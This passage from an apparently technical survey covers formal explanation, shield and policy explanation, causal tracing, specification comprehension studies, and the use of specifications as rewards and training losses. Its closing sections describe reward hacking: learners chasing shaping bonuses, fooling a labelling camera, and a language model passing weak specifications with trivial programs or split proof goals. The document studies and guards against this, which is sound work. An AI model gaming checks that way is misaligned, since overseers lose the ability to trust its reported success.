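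Adding pixels to the list can only make the guarantee harder to prove, so a binary search works and takes about ten verifier calls for an image of 784 pixels. On a small MNIST network, ViTaX took 12 seconds per image and VeriX took 700. On a traffic-sign network, ViTaX took 47 seconds and VeriX took 1,536.

ViTaX lists pixels that may change, so its result is not an abductive explanation, which lists pixels that must stay fixed. Its guarantee also covers only the chosen class, so the classifier could still label the stop sign as a no-passing sign.

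This makes the reported sizes hard to interpret. Wang and colleagues count shorter lists as better and report averages of 121 pixels for MNIST and 31 for traffic signs, compared with 472 and 765 for VeriX. But a list can also be short because the guarantee fails after only a few pixels have changed. In one of their tests, a less precise verifier produced shorter lists than the exact one (111 pixels against 130) because it could prove less.

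ViTaX was also tested on larger networks, including a residual network with 694,000 parameters, and took about a minute per image. These tests covered ten images per network and used a different verification method, CP-Star. The paper cites a work on probabilistic robustness analysis for CP-Star, so the guarantees in these tests are probably statistical rather than proofs.

### The dispute over Shapley values

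SHAP, a widely used explanation tool, scores each feature using the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members. Revealing an applicant's features one at a time can change the expected prediction at each step, and a feature's exact score is the average change it causes over all possible orders.

Suppose half of all applicants have a high income, 90% have no default and half have a guarantor, all independently. Ana's chance of approval then depends on what is known about her:

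| Known about Ana | Chance of approval |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.725 |
| High income | 0.95 |
| No default | 0.75 |
| No guarantor | 0.45 |
| High income, no default | 1 |
| High income, no guarantor | 0.9 |
| No default, no guarantor | 0.5 |
| Everything | 1 |

In two of the six orders, "no guarantor" comes first and changes the chance by −0.275. It changes the chance by −0.05 when it comes after income and before default, by −0.25 when it comes after default and before income, and by 0 in the two orders where it comes last. The average over the six orders is −0.14. The same calculation gives 0.36 for income and 0.06 for default.

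João Marques-Silva and Xuanxiang Huang argue that such scores can mislead. They call a feature relevant if it appears in at least one abductive explanation. By this definition, Ana's clean record is relevant to her approval and the guarantor is not, yet the guarantor's score is more than twice as large in absolute value. They have also constructed classifiers in which a relevant feature scores exactly zero.

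One reply is that the scores measure how much learning each fact changes Ana's expected chance of approval. Learning that she has no guarantor lowers that chance, while learning that she has no default barely raises it, because few applicants have defaulted. This is a fair defence of the arithmetic, but it does not justify telling Ana that her missing guarantor mattered more to the decision than her clean record, because the model would have refused her if she had defaulted.

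Another reply is to keep the Shapley value but change how each set of features is valued. Instead of using the expected prediction, one can give a set the value 1 if it guarantees the prediction and 0 otherwise. Income and default then score 0.5 each, and the guarantor scores 0. Marques-Silva and co-authors have themselves proposed scores of this kind. Calculating them exactly takes a lot of computation, because a verifier has to check every set of features.

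Defenders of SHAP can also reasonably point out that specially constructed classifiers do not show how often the problem occurs in trained models, and that SHAP can approximate scores for models far too large for a verifier to handle. However, neither point helps a user tell whether a particular score is misleading.

### Size, choice and impossible inputs

One problem with formal explanations is their size. The average VeriX+ explanation for the convolutional CIFAR-10 network contains 54% of the pixels, which hardly narrows down the reason for a prediction. Size depends partly on how the network was trained. When Wu and colleagues trained an MNIST network on deliberately perturbed images as well as ordinary ones, its explanations for correct predictions shrank from 177 to 128 pixels, and the share of correctly classified digits for which every pixel was free rose from 4% to 52%.

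A large explanation can warn that a prediction is wrong or that an input is unfamiliar. For the network with ordinary training, explanations averaged 177 pixels when the prediction was right and 399 when it was wrong. A classifier that used both size and confidence to identify wrong predictions was right for 82% of MNIST images, but about half of the predictions in that test were wrong. At a realistic, lower error rate, most of its alarms would be false. Size also helped to detect unfamiliar inputs. When the researchers showed an MNIST network a random traffic sign and a random digit, the sign had the larger explanation about 98% of the time. But computing an explanation took tens of seconds per image, which is too slow to check camera images as they arrive.

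Explanations are also often not unique. A bank could tell Ben that he got the loan because of his guarantor, and he might never learn that his income and record were also enough. Both explanations are correct, and the order in which the algorithm frees the features determines which one he hears. Listing all explanations would solve this for Ben but not for an image, which may have an enormous number of them. Contrastive explanations help when one consists of a single feature, because that feature then belongs to every abductive explanation, as income and default each do for Ana.

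The definition also covers every combination of feature values, including impossible ones. Suppose this bank's applicants with a high income never have a default. Ana's income alone then guarantees approval for every possible applicant, but her explanation must still include her clean record because the definition also counts high earners with a default. Requiring the guarantee only for inputs that satisfy a constraint, here "high income implies no default", shrinks her explanation to {income}. But if the constraint is wrong and a high earner with a default applies without a guarantor, the model refuses the loan and the guarantee fails.

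Nobody can write such a constraint over the raw pixels of an image. Restricting the changes to a neighbourhood is a rough substitute. At ε = 5%, the neighbourhood still includes noise patterns that no camera would produce, but excludes an ordinary shadow that darkens part of a traffic sign by 30%.

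## Explaining behaviour over time to people

An abductive explanation covers a single prediction, but a collision usually follows from several decisions in a row. People who work with a machine-learned system may want to know why a policy chose an action, a monitor reported a violation, or an enforcer refused an action. A refused tool call breaks a written rule, but a shield's refusals are harder to explain because a program computed its decisions from a model, usually as a large table of the allowed actions for every state.

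### Explaining a shield

Rieder, Pranger and colleagues (2025), in *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, describe the table with small decision trees, which are series of yes-or-no tests that end in an answer. Their method starts from the risk of each action, which the shield needs anyway, and sorts the states into four groups:

- safe: the risk of every action is at most the threshold ε;
- critical: some actions exceed the threshold and others don't;
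- dangerous: every action exceeds the threshold, but nothing has gone wrong yet;
- unsafe: the system has already violated the specification.

For the toy car at speed 3, with a threshold of zero, gaps below 1 are unsafe, gaps of 1 to 3 are dangerous, gaps of 4 to 10 are critical, and larger gaps are safe.

The explanation has three levels:

1. Before the system runs, a program learns a tree that puts every state into its group.
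2. At run time, the user can ask about a critical or dangerous state. The program then builds a second tree, which covers only the states that end at the same leaf of the first tree and shows which actions the shield allows in each.
3. If the user asks about a particular refused action, the program lists the most likely runs that start with this action, continue with the safest actions and still violate the specification. It stops when their combined probability exceeds ε.

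Suppose the car is at gap 6 and speed 3, and the learner tries to keep the speed. The first tree classifies the state as critical, because the car can stop in time if it brakes now but not if it accelerates first. The second tree shows that the shield allows only braking. The third level shows that keeping the speed would reduce the gap to 3, and full braking would then reduce it to 1 and then 0. One run is enough here because nothing is random. In an experiment with slippery ice, the shield blocked a move because the listed runs ended in a hole with a total probability of 0.08, above the threshold of 0.075.

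A tree's size depends on the tests it can use. If it can only compare the toy car's gap and speed with constants, it needs different thresholds for each speed. For speeds 0 to 4, a first-level tree that splits on the speed has 27 nodes, counting tests and answers. If the tree can also test where the car would stop under full braking, either now or after accelerating once, seven nodes are enough for all speeds. But somebody has to think of these tests, and Rieder and colleagues wrote theirs by hand.

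They measured the following sizes for highway driving and for a model of the taxiing aircraft:

| Task | Shield's table | One tree for the whole shield | First tree | Second tree, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two lanes, fixed speed | 358 | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| Two lanes, variable speed | 3,553 | 113 | 9 | 33 |
| Three lanes, fixed speed | 8,355 | 18 | 17 | 2.5 |
| Three lanes, variable speed | 232,216 | 555 | 57 | 45.1 |
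| Taxiing | 1,105 | 39 | 21 | 6 |
| Taxiing, slippery ground | 1,107 | 37 | 33 | 5 |

The trees are far smaller than the tables, but most of this reduction comes from using a tree, not from splitting the explanation into levels. The split helps a lot in the two tasks with variable speed and very little in the others. Some trees are also much larger than average, such as a second-level tree with 81 nodes in the two-lane task with variable speed.

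The trees reproduce the shield's decisions exactly, but they don't explain the learned policy. At gap 12 and speed 2, the shield allows the toy car to do anything, so the trees can't show why the car accelerates. They also rely on the shield's model. In the three-lane task with variable speed, Rieder and colleagues saw a few crashes during shielded training because the model wasn't fully accurate. Building a second-level tree took roughly one to four seconds, which is fast enough for reviewing an incident but too slow for reacting in traffic.

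### Turning a policy into a decision tree

To explain the policy itself, one can train a decision tree to imitate it. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, did this mainly because trees are easier to verify than networks. Their algorithm, VIPER, works as follows:

1. Let the trained network control the system, and record every state together with the network's action.
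2. Train a decision tree to predict these actions.
3. Let the tree control the system, and record what the network would have done in each state the tree reaches.
4. Add these records to the data, train a new tree, and repeat. At the end, keep the tree that performs best.

The third step is needed because an imperfect tree reaches states that the network would have avoided, and the tree must learn how to act in them. VIPER also gives more weight to states where the worst action would greatly reduce the reward. For the toy car at speed 3, a wrong action at gap 4 causes a collision, while at gap 50 it hardly matters. In the video game Pong, this weighting reduced the tree needed for a perfect score from 7,967 nodes to 769.

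| Task | Nodes in the tree | Tree's reward | Network's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atari Pong | 769 | 21 | 21 |
| Simplified Pong | 31 | 250 | 250 |
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 3 | 200 | 200 |
| Half-cheetah, a simulated running robot | 9,757 | 4,014 | 4,189 |

The tree earned about 4% less reward than the network on the running robot, and both had the maximum score on the other tasks. The Pong trees received the positions of the ball and paddle as numbers, so these results don't show that a tree could replace a network that reads camera images.

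In simplified Pong, the network scored perfectly over 50 games, and the tree also played perfectly. But a solver found a starting position from which the tree could lose, because the paddle moved back and forth near the edge of the screen and missed the ball. Adding one test at the top of the tree fixed this, and so did making the paddle slightly longer. With either fix, the solver proved in under five seconds that the tree never loses, assuming a minimum vertical speed for the ball.

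The proof covers the tree and not the network, so it's only useful if the tree replaces the network as the controller. If the network stays in control, the tree only approximates its behaviour and may be wrong in the state someone asks about. Bastani and colleagues note that the network did not have the tree's fault, but they could not tell whether it had others.

A tree can also be too large to explain much. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that a program can always extract from a VIPER tree the rules that led to an action, but people can't work through a deep tree. Smaller trees may be possible, since *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) reports that VIPER's trees don't achieve the best trade-off between size and performance.

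### Tracing a violation to its causes

A monitor reports when a specification failed, but the mistake may have happened before then. In the toy car's earlier collision, the car started at gap 12 and speed 3 and braked only at gaps of 5 or less. It kept its speed for three steps and then braked for two, so it was already braking when the monitor output "false".

We can find the mistake by looking for the smallest change to the car's actions that would have avoided the collision. Suppose the car can either brake or keep its speed, and we change just one action.

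| Change | Gaps | Collision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12, 9, 6, 3, 1, 0 | yes |
| Brake at step 1 | 12, 10, 8, 6, 5, 5 | no |
| Brake at step 2 | 12, 9, 7, 5, 4, 4 | no |
| Brake at step 3 | 12, 9, 6, 4, 3, 3 | no |

Braking at any of the first three steps would have been enough, so the cause is that the car didn't brake at any of them. Its last chance was at gap 6.

If the car had started at gap 8 and taken the same five actions, braking at step 1 would still have been enough. Braking only at step 2 or only at step 3 would not have been enough, but braking at both would. The cause is now that the car kept its speed at step 1 and again at step 2, step 3 or both.

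*Synthesis of Temporal Causality* (Finkbeiner, Frenkel and colleagues, 2024) develops this idea for traces in general. It describes a cause as a temporal property, such as "the car doesn't brake in the first three steps". Many earlier tools instead highlight the events that contributed to a violation. Such a tool would highlight steps 1, 2 and 3 in both toy examples, which hides the difference between the examples.

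In their definition, a property C is the cause of an effect E on a given trace if three conditions hold:

- the trace satisfies both C and E;
- the closest traces that don't satisfy C don't satisfy E either;
- no narrower property meets these conditions.

Only changes to the system's inputs count towards the distance between traces. In the toy example, the inputs are the car's actions, and the gaps don't count because they follow from the actions.

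The toy car has only 32 possible sequences of five actions, so we could try them all. For infinite traces, Finkbeiner and colleagues build an automaton that accepts a trace if some trace at least as close to the original avoids the effect. The traces it rejects make up the cause.

With infinite traces, there may also be no closest trace. Suppose a car brakes at every step, and we want the closest trace on which it eventually stops braking for good. Whichever trace we pick, we can get a closer one by letting the car brake once more. The researchers therefore changed the second condition to require that, for every trace that doesn't satisfy C, there is a trace at least as close that avoids E.

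Some violations involve several runs, such as two loan applications that together break monotonicity. *Explaining Hyperproperty Violations* (2022) extends a related definition of cause to these cases.

A cause found in this way is not necessarily the best thing to fix. Braking at step 1 or step 3 would prevent the collision, but an engineer would probably prefer step 3 because it slows the car less. The result also depends on which inputs the analysis may change. If it could also change the obstacle's position, moving the obstacle would count as another way to avoid the collision.

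### Do people understand specifications?

Researchers often describe temporal logic as easy for people to interpret, but they rarely check. *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that made this claim, and none had tested it on anyone but its own authors.

They then ran an experiment with 62 adults, most of them volunteers from the general public and some from formal-methods research groups. After an introduction to STL and some practice questions, each participant judged 30 cases. Each case had a map for a simple game of capture the flag and an STL specification for the blue team's plans. The participant had to decide whether every plan that met the specification would win, some such plan could lose, or no plan could meet it. The specification appeared as a formula, as indented English text or as a decision tree.

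Average accuracy was 45%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Half of the specifications were valid, meaning that every plan they permitted would win, so always answering "valid" would have scored about 50%.

Participants tended to answer "valid". They were right more often than wrong on valid specifications, but wrong more often than right on specifications that allowed a loss. Approving a specification that permits failure is the more dangerous mistake. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may look for one winning plan and stop there. For example, suppose the toy car should stop within ten steps without a collision, and the specification is F[0,10](v = 0). A reader can easily imagine a car that brakes early and meets both the goal and the specification. But a car that hits the obstacle and then stops within ten steps also satisfies the specification.

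Familiarity with formal methods helped only a little. Its correlation with the score was 0.28, and scores varied a lot even among the 13 participants familiar with formal methods. These participants were also very confident, about equally so whether they were right or wrong.

The format made no significant difference to accuracy, although participants preferred the English text. This is somewhat discouraging for shield explanations, which also use decision trees. However, the participants had to consider every plan a specification allowed, while someone who asks about a refused action only needs to follow one path through a tree. Checking a single case seems to be easier. Siu and colleagues reanalysed an earlier study, in which students and researchers judged whether one trace satisfied an LTL formula, and found higher accuracy than in their own experiment. But the participants in the earlier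 study all had some training and chose between two answers instead of three.

*STL: Still Tricky Logic* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024) tested whether practice with examples helps, using 55 people and a similar game. One group only judged whether each specification was valid. The other two groups had to draw three winning paths that met the specification before answering "valid", or one losing path that met it before answering "invalid". In one of these two groups, a monitor also checked whether the paths met the specification.

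Average accuracy was 65%, and the three groups did not differ significantly. The increase from 45% doesn't show that people had become better at the task, because this study offered only two answers. If valid and invalid specifications were equally common, guessing would be right about half the time. The requirement also has a weakness, because three winning paths can't show that every permitted path wins.

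Software can also generate the examples. STL Debugger, described in *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024), lets users write a formula, inspect what it means and revise it if it isn't what they intended. The researchers found it useful when they formalised driving scenarios, but this is their own impression, not the result of a controlled test.

### Correct explanations and useful explanations

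A program can check whether an explanation is correct, for example by comparing a shield's trees with its table in every state, or by simulating the toy car to confirm that braking at step 3 avoids the collision. Finding out whether an explanation helps someone make a decision requires an experiment with people. Rieder and colleagues did not run one, and instead measured explainability by the number of nodes. Node count may be a poor substitute, because the length and depth of a specification had no significant effect on accuracy in the capture-the-flag study, although all of the specifications were fairly short.

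Asking people whether an explanation helped isn't enough either, because the participants who preferred English text were no more accurate with it. Hurley and colleagues also cite a 2023 review of experiments on explainable AI, in which people performed very poorly even when they reported more understanding and trust.

A better experiment would measure the decisions people make after seeing an explanation. For example, an operator might be able to override a shield that sometimes blocks actions by mistake because of an error in its model. A useful explanation would help the operator override more of the mistaken blocks without overriding more of the correct ones. The tendency to answer "valid" suggests that operators might accept too many of the shield's decisions, but results from a game of capture the flag are not enough to establish this.

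To spot such errors, the operator also needs to know what the shield assumes. The trees for the toy car's shield don't show its assumption that the obstacle stays still, so they could correctly explain a decision that leads to a collision with a rolling obstacle.

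## Using specifications as rewards and training losses

The methods so far check, correct or explain a learned system. A specification can also influence what the system learns. In reinforcement learning it becomes the reward, and in ordinary network training it becomes part of the loss, the number that training minimizes. Training this way doesn't prove that the system meets the specification, so the trained system still needs testing or verification.

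### From a formula to a reward

Suppose a robot moves along a corridor of six squares, numbered 0 to 5. It starts on square 2. It must collect a parcel from square 0 and deliver it to square 4, and it must not enter square 5, a closed zone, on the way. If p, d and z mean that the robot is at the parcel, at the delivery address and in the closed zone, the formula is

¬z U (p ∧ (¬z U d)).

It becomes a reward in four steps:

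1. Translate the formula into an automaton, as for a monitor.
2. Run the automaton alongside the MDP. After each move, a labelling function reports which of p, d and z hold, and the automaton takes a step.
3. Show the learner both the robot's square and the automaton's state.
4. Pay a reward when the automaton takes an accepting transition, which here is the one that completes the delivery.

The result is a reward machine, a finite automaton that tracks progress on a task and pays out reward on its transitions. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, develop the idea with a robot that fetches coffee. The parcel version has two working states and two final ones:

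| State | Event | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No parcel | reaches the parcel | carrying | 0 |
| No parcel | enters the closed zone | failed | 0 |
| Carrying | reaches the address | delivered | 1 |
| Carrying | enters the closed zone | failed | 0 |

On any other event, the machine stays in its current state and gives no reward. Without discounting, a policy's expected total reward equals its probability of satisfying the formula.

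A reward that depends only on the robot's position, or on its moves from one square to the next, cannot do this. Fetching the parcel and returning to the starting point (2, 1, 0, 1, 2) should earn 0, and so should going to the address without a parcel (2, 3, 4). A successful delivery is the first trip followed by the second, so it would also earn 0. The policy needs memory too, because on square 2 the robot should go left before it has the parcel and right afterwards. A programmer could add "carrying" to the state by hand, but the automaton adds it automatically.

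For tasks that never end, rewarding every accepting transition can favor a policy that is more likely to fail. Suppose a robot must patrol two rooms forever, and the automaton takes an accepting transition after every lap. A short route takes 10 steps per lap, but the robot has a 10% chance of getting stuck at the start and never completing a lap. A long route takes 20 steps per lap and is safe. With a reward of 1 per lap, the short route earns an average of 9 per 100 steps and the long route earns 5, so the learner chooses the short route.

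One remedy is to discount only at accepting transitions. Each one gives a reward of 1 − β and multiplies all later rewards by β, a number just below 1. A run with infinitely many laps then has a total reward of (1 − β)(1 + β + β² + …) = 1, however long the laps take. The short route now has a value of 0.9 and the long route a value of 1, equal to their probabilities of satisfying the formula.

### Learning faster with a reward machine

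A learner with access to the machine's rules can learn more from each step. Suppose the robot moves from square 3 to square 4 without the parcel. It receives no reward, but under the rules the same move would have earned 1 in the state "carrying". After every move, Toro Icarte and colleagues' method, counterfactual experiences for reward machines (CRM), computes what would have happened in each state of the machine and learns from all of these cases. By the time the robot first picks up a parcel, it may already have learned the way to the address.

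A second method, hierarchical learning (HRM), trains a separate policy for each transition of the machine and a higher-level policy that chooses among them. It often learns faster at first, but it trains each low-level policy to complete its own transition as quickly as possible, regardless of what comes next.

Toro Icarte and colleagues compared both methods with standard algorithms that were given the machine's current state but not its rules. CRM and HRM learned faster in every experiment. The difference was clearest with a simulated running robot that had to go back and forth between two points as often as possible in 1,000 steps. By the end of training, CRM completed about nine laps and HRM about six. HRM ran at full speed until it reached each point and then overshot, while CRM learned to slow down in time. The standard algorithm was no better than random even after 30 million steps,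 which took more than three days of computation.

CRM helps less when a learner rarely makes progress on one stage while attempting another. In a second task, the same robot had to run past a series of markers and earned a reward only at the last. HRM reached the last marker in under 90 steps, while CRM was unreliable and took about 120 in some runs. Both methods need more computation per step, since CRM makes one update for every state of the machine.

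All of this assumes that the labelling function is correct. If a camera reports a delivery that never happened, the machine still gives the reward, and the learner may find it easier to fool the camera than to deliver the parcel.

### Rewards that count

A reward machine is a finite automaton, so it can't count without limit. If the robot reads a number N on a sign and must then deliver N parcels, the machine needs separate states for every possible N. Donnelly, Ferrando and Belardinelli (2025), in *Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language*, instead write the reward in a language designed for monitors. A specification in this language can store N in a variable and reduce it by one after each delivery. The monitor sends its verdict and current state to the learner, which earns a reward based on the verdict and can earn smaller ones for progress.

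They tested this on a small grid where the robot read a number N from 1 to 10, then had to visit two letters in order and a third letter N times. Their method learned the task for every N tested. The rival method, an automaton with counters, failed above N = 3 only because the researchers had built it for inputs up to 3. Within that range, it learned faster when it also used counterfactual experience. The comparison therefore shows that the new language makes such tasks easier to write down, but not that it makes them easier to learn.

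In another test, the researchers fixed N at 1 and compared their method with an earlier system that used the same monitors but hid their state from the learner. The new system learned the task reliably within 1,000 episodes, but the earlier one didn't. As in the corridor problem, the same move may be right or wrong depending on what the robot has already done. But if the monitor's variables can grow without limit, the monitor has infinitely many states, and the usual proof that simple table-based learning finds the best policy no longer applies.

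### Reward shaping

The delivery reward is sparse, so an untrained learner may wander for a long time before it earns anything. Reward shaping adds extra rewards for progress, but if these are poorly chosen, the learner can end up pursuing them instead of the task. In one early experiment, a learner that was supposed to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal learned to ride in circles, repeatedly collecting a bonus that had seemed reasonable.

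Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of bonus that avoids this. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and a move from s to s′ earns an extra γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where γ is the discount factor. Over a run s₀, s₁, …, s_T, the extra rewards add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γ^(T−1)[γΦ(s_T) − Φ(s_(T−1))]

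= γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀), because every other term cancels,

= −Φ(s₀), if Φ is 0 in every terminal state.

Every policy's total changes by the same amount, so the best policy stays the best. In a run that never ends, the term γ^T Φ(s_T) shrinks to zero by itself if γ is below 1 and Φ is bounded. Conversely, Ng and colleagues proved that any extra reward of another form, except a rescaling of the original reward, can make a worse policy look best in some MDP.

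The condition on terminal states is easy to break. Suppose a robot on a grid is carrying a parcel to an address three squares straight ahead. The second of these squares is a closed zone where the episode ends, and a detour around it takes five steps. Delivery earns a reward of 1, and γ is 0.9. The designer sets the potential to 10 minus the distance to the address, which gives 9 in the closed square and 10 at the address. If we leave out the constant −Φ(s₀), entering the closed zone is worth 0.9² × 9 = 7.29 and delivery is worth 0.9⁴ × 1 + 0.9⁵ × 10 = 6.56, so the best policy is to drive into the closed zone. If the potential is 0 in both final squares, entering the closed zone is worth 0 and delivery is worth 0.66.

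Some researchers break the condition deliberately. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) points out that when the only reward is for reaching a goal, terminal potentials of 0 give all unsuccessful runs from the same start the same total reward. Its method therefore keeps non-zero potentials at the end, giving up the guarantee to learn faster.

Toro Icarte and colleagues compute potentials automatically by treating the reward machine as a small MDP. For the parcel machine with γ = 0.9, "carrying" has a value of 1 and "no parcel" a value of 0.9. The potentials are the negatives of these values, and 0 for the final states. Entering the closed zone therefore gives an immediate reward of 0.9 or 1, which is poor guidance early in training, even though the best policy is unchanged. Potentials with the opposite sign would give a penalty of 0.9 or 1 instead. In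 their experiments, shaping helped the standard algorithm and CRM on grids, but not in the continuous tasks.

### Robustness values as reward

The robustness value of an STL formula offers another way around sparse rewards, because it also measures how close a failed run came to success. For a formula such as G(d ≥ 1), the learner can even receive this value in steps. The machine stores the smallest margin so far, and the reward for each step is the change in that number. On the toy car's first trace, the margins are 11, 8, 5, 3, 2 and 2, so the rewards are −3, −3, −2, −1 and 0. Added to the starting value of 11, they give 2, the robustness value of the whole trace.

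But a policy that maximises the average robustness value may not be the most likely to satisfy the formula. Suppose gentle braking always gives a robustness value of 2. Hard braking gives 5 in 80% of runs, but in the other 20% the car skids and crashes, giving −3. Hard braking then averages 0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 3 = 3.4, so the learner chooses it over gentle braking. With a reward of 1 for satisfying the formula and 0 for violating it, gentle braking would average 1 and hard braking 0.8, so the learner would choose gentle braking.

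Capping the robustness value at a small positive number reduces this problem, since extra distance then adds no reward. The designer can also keep the 0-or-1 reward and use the robustness value only as a shaping potential, set to 0 in terminal states. The learner still gets feedback at every step, and by the shaping theorem the best policy doesn't change. When a formula combines a distance with a speed, the choice of units also affects which requirement the learner works on first, but with shaping that choice changes only how fast it learns.

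### What finite data can guarantee

Even a correct reward doesn't ensure that a learner finds a good policy. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, ask when an algorithm can guarantee one. They require that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the learned policy's chance of satisfying the formula is within ε of the best possible. The number of steps the algorithm needs may depend on δ, ε and the number of states and actions, but not on the unknown transition probabilities.

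They prove that an algorithm can provide this guarantee for every environment only if the formula is finitary, meaning that some fixed number of steps is always enough to determine whether it holds. Neither "eventually deliver the parcel" nor "never enter the closed zone" is finitary.

An example with a robot in a room with two buttons shows why. Each press of one button opens the way to the address with probability p, and each press of the other drops the robot into a pit with probability p. Otherwise nothing happens. If the robot keeps pressing the same button, it is certain to eventually reach the address or fall into the pit, depending on the button. The learner doesn't know which button is which.

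After N presses in training, the chance that nothing has happened is (1 − p)^N. The learner then has to guess, and in at least one of the two possible rooms it guesses wrong at least half the time. To keep the chance of failure below δ, it needs ½(1 − p)^N ≤ δ, or

N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p).

For δ = 0.05, this is about 2,300 presses if p is 0.001 and 2.3 million if p is one in a million. Since p is unknown and could be even smaller, no fixed number of presses is enough. Yang and colleagues also ran several existing algorithms on this problem, and the algorithms needed more samples as p fell.

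A deadline makes the formula finitary. If the robot has only 100 steps and p is one in a million, the right button succeeds with a probability of at most 0.0001, so choosing the wrong one lowers the chance of success by at most that much. If p is large enough to matter within 100 steps, the learner can discover it with a manageable amount of data. Discounting has a similar effect because a delivery in the distant future counts for very little. Geometric LTL, another of the variants they list, gives each temporal operator a random deadline.

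These changes also alter the task. Suppose one route delivers the parcel in 5 steps with probability 0.9 and another always delivers it in 20. With γ = 0.99, the first is worth 0.9 × 0.99⁵ = 0.86 and the second 0.99²⁰ = 0.82, so the learner takes the less reliable route. A γ closer to 1 would reverse this, but how close it must be depends on the same unknown probabilities. If engineers know a lower limit on p, they can keep the original formula and still get a guarantee. Robust shields sometimes make a similar assumption.

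A long training run doesn't by itself guarantee that an LTL task is learned, but the theorem concerns the worst possible environment, so it doesn't imply that learning usually fails.

### Training losses made from logic

When a network learns from labelled examples rather than rewards, a logical formula can add a term to its loss. Training lowers the loss through small changes to the weights, and a true-or-false result doesn't indicate which changes would lower it. A differentiable logic therefore translates each formula into a number that changes gradually with the network's output.

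In DL2, a logic designed for neural networks, 0 means "true" and larger numbers mean worse violations. The comparison a ≤ b becomes max(0, a − b), "and" becomes addition and "or" becomes multiplication. Suppose a network outputs a steering value s and must turn clearly left or clearly right, written as s ≤ −1 or s ≥ 1. At s = 0.2, the output violates the two parts by 1.2 and 0.8, so the loss is 1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96. Training lowers the loss by moving s towards 1, the nearer of the two solutions, where the loss reaches 0.

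Fuzzy logics use truth values from 0 (false) to 1 (true). The Gödel version takes the smaller value for "and" and the larger for "or", much as the robustness value does. Only the worse half of an "and" then affects the loss, so improving the other half doesn't reduce it. Adding the values avoids this but lets the requirement with the largest numbers dominate the loss. *A General Framework for Property-Driven Machine Learning* (Flinkow, Casadio and colleagues, 2025) cites proofs that no differentiable logic has all the desirable properties.

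Implication causes a different problem. One fuzzy version of "P implies Q" is 1 − x + xy, where x and y are the truth values of P and Q. Training can increase this value by making Q truer or by making P less true. For instance, a network could satisfy "if you are confident, be right" by never being confident.

Flinkow and colleagues avoid this by allowing P to restrict only the inputs, which the network can't change. Their method has four steps:

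1. Turn P into a box of inputs, with a lower and an upper limit for each variable.
2. Search the box for the input where the network violates Q most.
3. Add the loss for Q at that input to the ordinary prediction loss, with a weight that balances the two.
4. Adjust the network to reduce the sum, and repeat.

They first trained a digit classifier on MNIST so that changing each pixel by up to 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 1, would change no output by more than 0.05.

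| Training | Digits classified correctly | Constraint holds on random changes | Constraint holds on the worst changes found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.3% | 85.6% | 0.5% |
| DL2 | 97.0% | 98.1% | 92.4% |
| Fuzzy logic | 86.3% | 99.2% | 92.2% |

The ordinary network in the first row passes most of the random tests but almost none of the harder ones, so random tests can be misleading here. DL2 greatly improves the result and lowers accuracy by about two percentage points. Fuzzy logic achieves roughly the same gain but lowers accuracy by 13 points. As with local robustness, a constant output would satisfy this constraint, so the prediction loss has to keep training away from that solution.

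The second experiment used a controller for a gliding drone, which outputs the position of the drone's centre of mass. This position can vary over a range of 0.012. The table gives the prediction error as a percentage of that range, and with ordinary training the error is 3%.

| Property | Holds on worst inputs, ordinary | Holds on worst inputs, DL2 | Error with DL2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pitch down when far above the path | 34% | 98% | 6% |
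| Moderate output when near the path at a suitable angle | 0% | 95% | 9% |
| Pitch up when near the path and descending fast | 0% | 95% | 10% |
| Small input changes cause only small output changes | 0% | 72% | 15% |

On the last property, fuzzy logic did better than DL2, reaching 94% with an error of 18%. The percentages are all multiples of 1/64, so each was probably measured on only 64 test cases. The study doesn't report whether a larger error makes the drone fly worse.

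"Worst" here means the worst that a search could find. Like any falsifier, the search may miss violations, and Flinkow and colleagues acknowledge that training with such losses provides almost no formal guarantee. They present it as preparation for a verifier, which is more likely to find a proof if the network already mostly satisfies the property. The boxes also restrict which properties can be used. The drone's original properties compared its height with its horizontal position, which fixed limits on each variable can't express.

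### Proof checkers and model checkers as rewards for language models

When a language model writes something that a program can check exactly, such as a proof in the language Lean, the result of the check can serve as a reward without human graders. The language model receives a formal statement and writes several proofs, the checker accepts or rejects each one, and training makes the accepted proofs more likely. A model checker, which examines every state of a finite model, can provide the reward when the language model writes a controller or a communication protocol.

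It is hard to get such a reward with an invalid proof, but the reward is as sparse as the delivery reward. If a model proves a statement once in 1,000 attempts, a batch of eight attempts contains a success less than 1% of the time, and the model learns nothing from the other batches. Lean lists the remaining goals after each step of a proof, so one could reward the model for every goal it closes. But the model could then split a goal into many trivial ones and collect a reward for each. Using the negative of the number of open goals as a potential removes this incentive, because the penalty for creating goals then roughly cancels the reward for closing them. As in the delivery task, the potential must be 0 whenever an attempt ends, even if the model gives up.

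The checker also doesn't test whether the specification matches what its author intended. If a model must write a sorting program and the specification requires only that the output be in ascending order, a program that always returns an empty list passes. The specification must also require that the output contain the same items as the input. A server that rejects every connection satisfies "every accepted request is eventually answered", and a theorem whose assumptions contradict each other can be proved whatever its conclusion is. In each case the check is correct and the model earns the full reward, so further training makes such answers more common.

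The risk is greater if the model also writes the specification, because it can then write one that is easy to satisfy. Someone else should therefore finalize the specification before training, after trying it on programs known to be wrong. If the empty-list program passes, the specification needs another clause. Keeping some tests out of the reward also helps. If the model's proofs pass more and more often but its programs do no better on those tests, the model has probably found a gap in the specification.

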